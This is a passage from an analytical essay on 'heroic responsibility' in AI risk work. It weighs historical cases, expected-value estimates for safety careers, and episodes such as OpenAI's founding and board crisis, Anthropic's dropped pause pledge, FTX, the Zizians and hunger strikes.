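Petrov and Arkhipov are weak examples of heroic responsibility because they held assigned posts. Petrov's duty was to assess and report alarms, and he did it well. He needed courage to contradict the computer, and he could have told himself that its warning wasn't his problem, but he didn't have to step outside his role.

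Cases like Petrov's are better evidence that it matters who holds certain posts. If Petrov had not been on duty that night, someone else would have been, so his impact was the difference between his judgement and that person's. Anyone who wants to follow his example can apply for a job where a good decision might matter enormously, but almost nobody in such a job will ever face a decision like his.

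### Morel and Schindler

E. D. Morel and Oskar Schindler fit the idea much better, since nobody expected either of them to act.

Morel was a clerk at a Liverpool shipping company that traded with the Congo, then the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium. Around 1900 he noticed that the ships came back full of rubber and ivory but went out carrying mostly guns and ammunition. Since almost nothing was going out to pay for the rubber, he concluded that soldiers must be forcing people to collect it. He left the company in 1901 and spent the next decade campaigning against the system.

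E. D. Morel's job gave him evidence of the abuses in the Congo but no means of using it, so he needed other people's help. Roger Casement, a British consul, investigated the abuses for the government and helped Morel found the Congo Reform Association in 1904. Missionaries supplied photographs and eyewitness accounts, and wealthy sympathisers paid many of the bills. Belgium took the colony from Leopold in 1908, though forced labour continued there.

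Historians can follow Morel's campaign closely through his letters and articles, but they can't tell how long Leopold would have kept the Congo without him. The American historian George Washington Williams had published detailed accusations against Leopold in 1890, and a British society was campaigning before Morel joined in. Their failure suggests Morel added something important, but Casement's report would probably have caused a scandal without him.

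Schindler was a German businessman and Nazi Party member who ran an enamelware factory in occupied Kraków. He used bribes to protect his Jewish workers. In 1944, when the nearby camp was closing, he got permission to move about 1,000 of them to a new factory in what is now the Czech Republic. About 1,200 people survived under his protection.

Schindler wasn't supposed to save anyone, but his factory, money and Nazi Party connections gave him means that almost nobody else had. He also depended on prisoners. Abraham Bankier ran much of the business. Mietek Pemper, the camp commandant's secretary, learned that only weapons factories would stay open and warned Schindler. Another prisoner, Marcel Goldberg, drew up much of Schindler's list.

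Schindler's is the best documented of the four counterfactuals, because his lists survive and historians know what happened to many of the prisoners who weren't on them. The workers of Julius Madritsch, who owned a clothing factory nearby, provide a rough comparison. Madritsch also treated his Jewish workers well but chose not to move his factory. About 60 of them got places on Schindler's list, and most of the others went to concentration camps. Some prisoners survived those camps, so Schindler probably saved somewhat fewer people than were on his lists.

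None of the four cases shows an outsider deciding to take on a civilisation-scale risk and measurably reducing it. Morel and Schindler took responsibility for something outside their jobs and changed a great deal, but neither faced a risk on that scale. Petrov and Arkhipov may have reduced one, but the decisions they faced came with their jobs.

### An estimate in expected lives

Since we can't settle the question from history, people who work on these risks often estimate the average effect of one more worker. Suppose 10,000 people work for a decade and together cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Each person's equal share of that reduction is 0.01 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected lives saved.

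The expected value of 8,000 lives saved per worker is an average over many imagined repetitions, not the number any worker actually saves. Each worker has something like a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference for everyone, and will almost certainly make no difference.

An equal share is also the wrong figure for someone deciding whether to join, because that decision depends on their counterfactual impact. Early workers can take the most useful tasks, so later ones usually add less. If the total effect grows with the square root of the number of workers, the 10,000th adds half the average, or 4,000 expected lives. Someone who joins when there are 1,100 workers, about the 2025 estimate for AI safety, adds roughly 12,000.

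The next adjustment is for replaceability. If the employer would otherwise hire somebody who would achieve 80% as much, the 10,000th worker's contribution is the remaining 20%, or 800 lives. The true figure could be higher, because the runner-up is then free to do something else useful.

Work to reduce a risk can also increase it, for example if a safety technique helps companies build dangerous AI sooner. Suppose such work has a 10% chance of doing harm, and the harm would be five times as large as the benefit. The average is then 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 of the original figure, or 320 lives. If the chance of harm is 20%, the average is below zero.

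| Assumption, each added to those above | Effect on extinction risk | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Falls by 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| Diminishing returns | Falls by 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
| A replacement would do 80% as well | Falls by 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| 10% chance of harm | Falls by 1 in 25 million | 320 |
| 20% chance of harm instead of 10% | Rises by 1 in 50 million | −160 |

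For comparison, the charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that its top charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so someone who gives them $10,000 a year for a decade saves about 20 people. Most of the figures in the table are far higher, but the last row shows that a small change in one guess can turn a great good into a harm. This is why Dai's worry about biased judgement matters so much.

Published estimates vary just as widely. In "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggested that $1 billion of well-targeted spending on AI safety would cut existential risk by at least 1 in 100,000. If a worker costs $200,000 a year, $1 billion pays for 500 people for a decade, so each would save about 160 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, once guessed that $10 billion spent on extinction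 risks of all kinds could cut the total risk by one percentage point. The same conversion gives 16,000 lives per worker. The 8,000 in the example lies between these two figures, but this does little to support it, because they differ by a factor of 100 and neither comes from a measurement.

Individual effects may also differ widely from the average. If ten of the 10,000 workers produce half of the benefit, each of those ten accounts for 4 million expected lives, and each of the others for about 4,000. A person can't tell in advance which group they will be in.

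### The 1% chance that is really 0.0001%

The critic of the 2025 talk warned that people mistake chances like 0.0001% for 1%. Suppose ten people start a project that would cut extinction risk by one percentage point if it worked. With a 1% chance of success, the project would save 0.01 × 0.01 × 8 billion = 800,000 expected lives, or 80,000 per person. With a 0.0001% chance, it would save only eight per person, fewer than the donor who gives $10,000 a year would save. Any risk of harm would lower the estimate further.

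It's easy to be wrong by this much without noticing. If the plan needs six separate things to go right and each has a 46% chance, the whole plan has about a 1% chance. If each has a 10% chance, the whole plan has a 0.0001% chance. Someone who is moderately too optimistic about every step will therefore overestimate the plan's chance by a factor of about 10,000. They may not notice the error, because a 1% chance and a one-in-a-million chance both just feel like long shots to most people.

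Experience won't correct the mistake quickly. If 100 projects each have a 1% chance of success, there is a 37% chance that all of them fail, so 100 failures are fairly weak evidence that the chances were lower. It would take about 300 failures to make the 1% figure look implausible, and nobody can attempt that many projects of this kind.

A defender can reply that someone who thinks the two figures equally likely should use the average, about 0.5%, and that the project still looks excellent. The arithmetic is correct, but it lets any project look worthwhile if somebody gives the optimistic figure a little weight. Yudkowsky refuses to justify his own work by multiplying a tiny chance by enormous stakes, and I think he is right, because people can always imagine larger stakes and have no way to check a chance that small.

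### What would narrow the disagreement

Employers could provide some of the missing evidence about replaceability. AI safety organisations know how their first and second choices for a job compared, and could track what rejected candidates did next. If the runners-up were nearly as good and mostly left the field, funding more jobs would help more than another volunteer. If important posts stayed empty for months, one more qualified person would matter a great deal.

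Historians could learn more about the two nuclear cases if Russia declassified the rest of its files on the submarine mission and its procedures for responding to a missile warning. Comparisons like the one between Schindler and Madritsch would help too. Researchers could look for campaigns where a leader died or quit early, and see whether someone else took over.

The small probabilities are harder to check, but people can test their estimates for the steps that lead to them. Before it starts, a team could write down its chance of reaching each milestone, such as getting a safety method to work or persuading a company to adopt it. If it gave 20 milestones a 46% chance each, it should reach about nine. If it reached only two, it would have good reason to think its 1% estimate should be closer to 0.0001%.

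## What has happened when people acted this way

Several people and companies have acted on a sense of responsibility for humanity's future, and some of them did great harm. Critics think this attitude leads people to overreach. Defenders suspect that people who would have overreached anyway use noble language to excuse it.

Two kinds of evidence help to separate these explanations. If the attitude really motivated someone, they should have expressed it in private before they had anything to excuse, and they should sometimes have given up something they wanted because of it. None of the people in these cases seems to have used Yudkowsky's phrase "heroic responsibility" to explain their actions, so the cases are evidence about the attitude, not the phrase.

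### Building the dangerous technology first

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent the entrepreneur Elon Musk an email that Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made public. Altman thought that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He had already written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. That December he, Musk and others launched OpenAI as a non-profit that would try to benefit everyone.

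This passes the first test because Altman gave the reason privately before the company existed. In 2023 he also posted that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai", though he was crediting Yudkowsky with getting people interested in powerful AI, not with teaching them an ethic.

The same lawsuit produced evidence of other motives. In September 2017, when the founders were arguing over who would control a planned for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman. They told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an AI dictatorship, so it made no sense to choose a structure in which he could become a dictator. They asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. In his diary that year, Brockman also wondered what would get him to a billion dollars. The founders couldn't tell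 whether their colleagues wanted responsibility or power, and some clearly wanted several things at once.

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021 as a company with more emphasis on safety. Its published reasoning resembles Altman's email. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. It also argues that some safety research needs the most advanced models, and that a successful careful company can push its competitors to be more careful.

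Acting on this view once put Anthropic at a commercial disadvantage. It had trained a first version of its chatbot, Claude, by the spring of 2022, but kept it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead in a huge new market. Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which is some evidence against greed, although they give up nothing until they fulfil the pledge.

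The argument for building first depends on how the other companies react. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if a careless company is the first to build superhuman AI, and a 10% chance if a careful company is. If a careful company enters the race with a one-in-three chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to about 16.7%. But a new competitor may also make everyone hurry. If the hurry raises every company's risk by a quarter, the overall risk is about 20.8%, slightly worse than if the careful company had stayed out. In this example, the benefit disappears once the hurry raises each company's risk by a fifth.

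Nobody knows the real figures, but the history suggests that the hurry matters. OpenAI's founders didn't trust Google, Anthropic's founders didn't trust OpenAI, and Musk and Sutskever each later left OpenAI and founded another AI company. Each new founder could say that somebody careful needed to build the technology they feared, but together they increased the number of companies racing to build it.

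Defenders of these founders can reply that Google would have built AI anyway, more slowly but perhaps with less public warning. This may be true, but any of these founders would also have believed it if they simply wanted to build AI.

### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board governed a non-profit, so it had the legal power to do this and a duty to the mission rather than to investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

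The evidence only partly supports the common description of the episode as a fight between safety and profit. Sutskever, one of the four directors who fired Altman, testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2025 that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Helen Toner, another of the four, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that the directors had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate found that the firing came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. OpenAI released only a summary of the investigation.

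Both sides said they were protecting the mission. During the crisis Altman posted that everything he had done was to keep the team "and its mission together". Wei Dai thought heroic responsibility seemed to justify this fight, but there are simpler explanations for it. Altman wanted his job back, and his employees were weeks away from a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion.

The directors were using authority that their role gave them, so ordinary duty explains what they did. A director who felt responsible for the outcome might have prepared better, for example by finding out what the staff would do and explaining the reasons fully on the first day. Sutskever testified that the process had been rushed and that the board was inexperienced. The directors' failure supports part of Harry's complaint, since making the right formal decision isn't the same as getting the result.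 It also supports the fear that boards are too weak to restrain an AI company, because this one used its strongest power and lost within a week.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more powerful models unless it had safety measures ready for them, even if that meant pausing. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models.

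Kaplan's reasoning is consequentialist. A company that pauses while others continue may lose its influence without making the world safer, so someone who cares only about the result will keep going. But the promise was useful mainly because it would bind the company even when it wanted to continue. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 against waiting for the moment of temptation to decide whether a rule still applies, and Anthropic reconsidered its rule as the pressure to break it grew.

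On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite the February decision. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, as well as people who want faster AI development. Signatures from such a mixed group show wide distrust of the company but not agreement about what it should do instead.

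Kaplan's February argument answers the charge about pausing alone, if one accepts that rivals wouldn't have followed. A company can decline to pause without trying to be first, so the argument doesn't answer the charge of racing.

The change also has a commercial explanation, since investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion that same month and a pause could have cost them a lot of money. But money can't explain everything the company did. In the same week that it gave up this limit on its own progress, it refused a Pentagon demand to lift two limits on its customers, the bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

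### The FTX fraud

Sam Bankman-Fried's case has the firmest legal findings. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was for a time the largest funder of effective altruism. In November 2023 a jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. His trading firm, Alameda Research, had secretly spent FTX customers' deposits. The judge put the customers' losses at $8 billion and sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

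Bankman-Fried had chosen finance as a student to earn money and give it away. The best evidence of how he thought about rules is the testimony of Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty. She said he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted into that view. Ellison was hoping for a lighter sentence, but her account fits what he said in public while he was still admired. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one. Bankman-Fried was willing to take the bet repeatedly.

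If Bankman-Fried plays ten times, the average outcome improves by about 22%, because each bet multiplies it by 1.02. But the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or roughly 1 in 840, and nearly all of the average comes from that one extremely lucky case. Someone who feels responsible for what happens should notice that ruin is by far the most likely result. Bankman-Fried's willingness to settle for a good gamble is therefore an odd fit for heroic responsibility, which for Harry means getting the job done.

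Commentators disagree about whether Bankman-Fried sincerely held the ideals of effective altruism. *FTX*, an essay published soon after the company collapsed, argued that he embodied the movement's "hardcore ideals". In a book reviewed by Lawfare, the financial journalist David Morris blames the fraud mainly on a belief that the ends justify the means, which he thinks Bankman-Fried learned from effective altruism. Morris considers greed, accident and negligence lesser causes.

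On the other side, Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) cited Bankman-Fried's admission that effective altruism was "mostly a front". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the phrase came from Kelsey Piper, the *Vox* reporter questioning him. He agreed with it but added that it wasn't all of it, and he was by then trying to explain FTX's collapse.

Verdict's *Maybe Sam Bankman-Fried Is an Altruist and a Crook* (2023) argues that he could have been both, which seems the most likely reading. He may have sincerely wanted to give the money away and also enjoyed power. Yudkowsky's account of corrupted hardware predicts this mixture, in which a person takes power for reasons that feel generous.

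The case is therefore good evidence against pursuing an outcome without moral constraints. The philosopher William MacAskill, who had encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn in order to give, had warned for years against pursuing outcomes that way. After the collapse, MacAskill condemned any misuse of customers' money and wrote of the goodwill his ideas had brought the company, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." His written warnings evidently didn't stop a major donor who didn't accept them.

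### The Zizians

The group that outsiders call the Zizians is the most violent case and the hardest to interpret, because courts have settled little of it. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* links members to six deaths since 2022. One member died during an attack on a landlord in California. The landlord was killed three years later, and a member faces trial for it. A member's parents died of gunshot wounds at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025, a shootout in Vermont killed a border patrol agent, David Maland, and another member.

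The accused deny much of this. Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could face the death penalty. In June 2026 Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents, according to VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026). The prosecutor acknowledged that there was no "smoking gun" and that it was hard to speculate about the motive. Zajko had denied the killings in an open letter, telling the public that it was "being lied to", according to CBS News' *Daughter of Pennsylvania couple who died says in new "open letter"*.

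Authorities describe Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz, as the group's apparent leader. She isn't charged with any of the killings in these reports. In November 2026 she was preparing to represent herself against a federal gun charge (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

The Zizians seem to have begun with ordinary altruistic aims. The profile *The Zizians* recounts that LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 hoping to earn money in technology and donate it to fight threats such as unaligned AI. *The Delirious, Violent, Impossible True Story of the Zizians*, a *Wired* account reposted by BahamasB2B, describes most of those involved as idealists at the start. LaSota later fell out with MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality.

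In *The Zizians*, an earlier warning with the same title as the profile, Mojave traces the group's conduct to several ideas, including functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. Under this theory, a person should choose the policy that would work best if other people could predict it. If everyone knows you will never give in to a threat, nobody gains by threatening you, so never giving in can be worthwhile even though fighting would sometimes make matters worse. Mojave writes that the group applied this everywhere, without asking whether the other side was far stronger.

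The reasoning fails if the other side can't predict your policy or doesn't care about it. In 2019 LaSota and four others, wearing masks and black robes, blocked the entrance to a venue where the Center for Applied Rationality was about to hold a reunion. Children were still on the site. Police treated the protest as a possible mass shooting and brought a helicopter. Witnesses told Mojave that the protesters screamed at them. Officers following standard procedure weren't going to back down because someone had a policy of never surrendering.

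Commenters under *What the fuck*, a LessWrong post about the group, disagreed about how much the theory was to blame. One thought LaSota had misread it as advice to "retaliate aggressively all the time". Another called that unfair to her and said she had taken seriously a theory that other rationalists profess but don't live by.

LaSota's beliefs about people may have mattered more. According to Mojave, LaSota believed that each half of the brain is a separate person, that most halves aren't good, and that only about one human in 400 has two good halves. She counted herself among them and told almost every recruit that they had only one good half. She also considered insects about as morally important as humans and thought eating meat was a mass crime. Anyone who believes all this will see nearly everyone else as an accomplice and has little reason to listen to them.

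Mojave doesn't mention heroic responsibility. LaSota recalled in a blog post that she had discussed the unilateralist's curse with someone, so she knew one of the standard warnings. Knowing about the curse doesn't protect someone who thinks those who disagree are wicked.

The wider rationalist community is still open to criticism. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs that grew up within it. According to a summary in *Asterisk Mag 11*, Brennan attributes them to a mixture of taking ideas seriously, a strong sense of agency and inward-looking talk about psychology. Heroic responsibility teaches something close to that sense of agency, but Brennan presents it as one factor among several, and the remedies include friends outside the group and moral guardrails.

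A commenter under *My Journey to the Dark Side*, a LessWrong post by another writer that discusses LaSota's ideas, blamed the seriousness of Yudkowsky's writing, which they thought was bound to attract people with a "meaning-shaped hole". If so, the writing attracts troubled people more than it causes their troubles, but it could still be dangerous because it brings them together. Leslie notes that most rationalists are appalled by the group, and that the man charged with killing the landlord had never met LaSota but had read her blog.

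### The attack on Altman's house

Authorities allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, then 20, travelled from Texas to San Francisco in April 2026 intending to kill OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he had written about the danger AI poses to humanity. An FBI affidavit described in NTD's *Man Charged After Molotov Cocktail Attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Home* (2026) alleges that he threw a firebomb at Altman's house, then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters, and was carrying his own "anti-AI" document when police arrested him.

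Nobody was hurt. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reported that prosecutors charged the man with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (Barr, 2026) reported that gunfire also struck the house a few days later, but that doesn't show that the shooting was also over AI.

If the allegations are true, his case meets the first test, since he wrote down his fears before the attack. The allegations also fit Dai's worry that a few people will act destructively on whatever they believe. But a person can fear extinction without accepting heroic responsibility, as most people who are frightened of AI do, and nothing the authorities have described shows where he got the idea that preventing it was up to him.

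In an earlier scare, in November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a former member of Stop AI, a protest group. The group said that he had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence, and that it had warned the police and the AI companies. Its members also felt responsible for stopping AI, and they acted on that responsibility by trying to restrain him.

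### Resignations and hunger strikes

Defenders of heroic responsibility can also point to less dramatic cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. To keep his shares, he had to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI. He refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

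The following month Piper published the terms of these agreements in *Vox*. OpenAI apologised, released former employees from the agreements and promised not to take back shares that people had earned. Kokotajlo kept his money, but he hadn't known he would when he refused. In June he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for protection for staff who raise concerns. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some of these staff, though other campaigners also worked for it.

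This is the defenders' strongest case. Kokotajlo accepted a large personal cost, broke no moral constraint and helped bring about a specific change. That change also required a journalist and other former employees, and it concerned what people may say about OpenAI, not how OpenAI builds AI.

Other resignations achieved less. Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control superhuman AI, left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The company broke up his team. Leike continued his work at Anthropic, a competitor, and his departure didn't obviously slow anything down. People who resign also give up their influence inside the company, and outsiders can't tell what they would have prevented by staying.

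In September 2025 three men went on hunger strike outside AI companies. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for about 30 days and demanded that it stop developing advanced AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet protested outside Google DeepMind in London and demanded only that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, promise to stop building more powerful models if the other leading companies did the same. Trazzi followed medical advice and ended his strike after a week, and Sheremet ended his after 16 days.

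Neither company met the demands. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in, and he said he thought so. This is close to what Trazzi had asked for, but Hassabis had long said he would prefer a slower pace, so the strike may not have influenced his answer. The strikers risked only their own health, which makes their protest a clear example of persistence within moral limits, though it is unclear whether it reduced any risk.

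### The growth of safety research

The growth of AI safety research since 2010 is the largest result that defenders of heroic responsibility can claim. Many early researchers took up the problem when it offered little money or prestige. Later growth also has more ordinary causes, including large donations and companies that need their products to work as intended.

Adding researchers doesn't automatically reduce risk. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Paul Christiano, Leike and Dario Amodei trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people around 900 pairs of short clips and asking which clip in each pair looked better. The method lets people teach an AI something they can recognise but can't easily define, so the team saw it as a step towards safe AI. Five years later OpenAI used a version of it to turn a model that continued text into ChatGPT, which set off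 the commercial race.

Christiano has argued that companies would soon have found the method anyway and that the research did more good than harm. He may be right, but the example shows that careful people with good motives can bring closer the danger they are trying to prevent. MIRI, which did the most to start the field, announced in January 2024 that it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time and would focus on persuading governments to stop the race.

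### How much weight the cases can bear

The grades below are for the strength of the evidence, not for how much good or harm each case did. A case that did great harm can be weak evidence if nobody knows what caused the harm.

| Case | Support for critics | Support for defenders | Main reason for the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding of OpenAI and Anthropic | Moderate | Weak | The founders gave the reason in advance, but nobody knows what would have happened without them |
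| OpenAI's board struggle | Weak | Weak | Jobs, money and distrust explain most of it |
| Anthropic's dropped promise | Moderate | Weak | The company gave up a safeguard for the sake of the outcome, but had commercial reasons too |
| FTX | Strong against ignoring moral constraints, weak against the bounded version | None | A jury established the fraud, and witnesses described his view of rules |
| The Zizians | Weak | None | The main cases are unresolved and other beliefs explain a lot |
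| Attack on Altman's house | Weak to moderate | None | The alleged motive is clear, but its source isn't |
| Kokotajlo's refusal | None | Moderate to strong | He accepted a real cost, and OpenAI changed its policy |
| Hunger strikes | None | Weak | The strikers kept within moral limits, but had no clear effect |
| Safety research | Weak | Moderate | The field grew enormously, but some of its work sped up AI |

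The cases aren't a fair sample, so adding up the rows would be a mistake. A fraud or a shooting makes the news, while a researcher who persuades a colleague to fix a dangerous flaw may not tell anyone. Inaction is even harder to see. If 50 engineers at AI companies noticed a serious problem last year and decided it was somebody else's job, there is no record of it. Most people who hold the attitude probably go to work, donate some money and never do anything a reporter would write about.

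A fair comparison would have to include people who never made the news. Suppose 5,000 people hold the attitude and five of them do something disastrous, a rate of 1 in 1,000. If equally ambitious people without the attitude do so at the same rate, the attitude explains none of the five. If their rate is 1 in 10,000, it may account for most of them. Nobody has counted either group, and even a perfect count would be hard to interpret with such small numbers, because if the average is five disasters, chance alone will produce eight or more about 13% of the time.

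The size of the disasters matters as well as the rate. If the other 4,995 people each did $1 million worth of good, the total would be about $5 billion, less than the $8 billion that the judge found FTX's customers had lost. But if one of them prevented a nuclear war, that would outweigh every case in the table, whether or not anyone ever found out.
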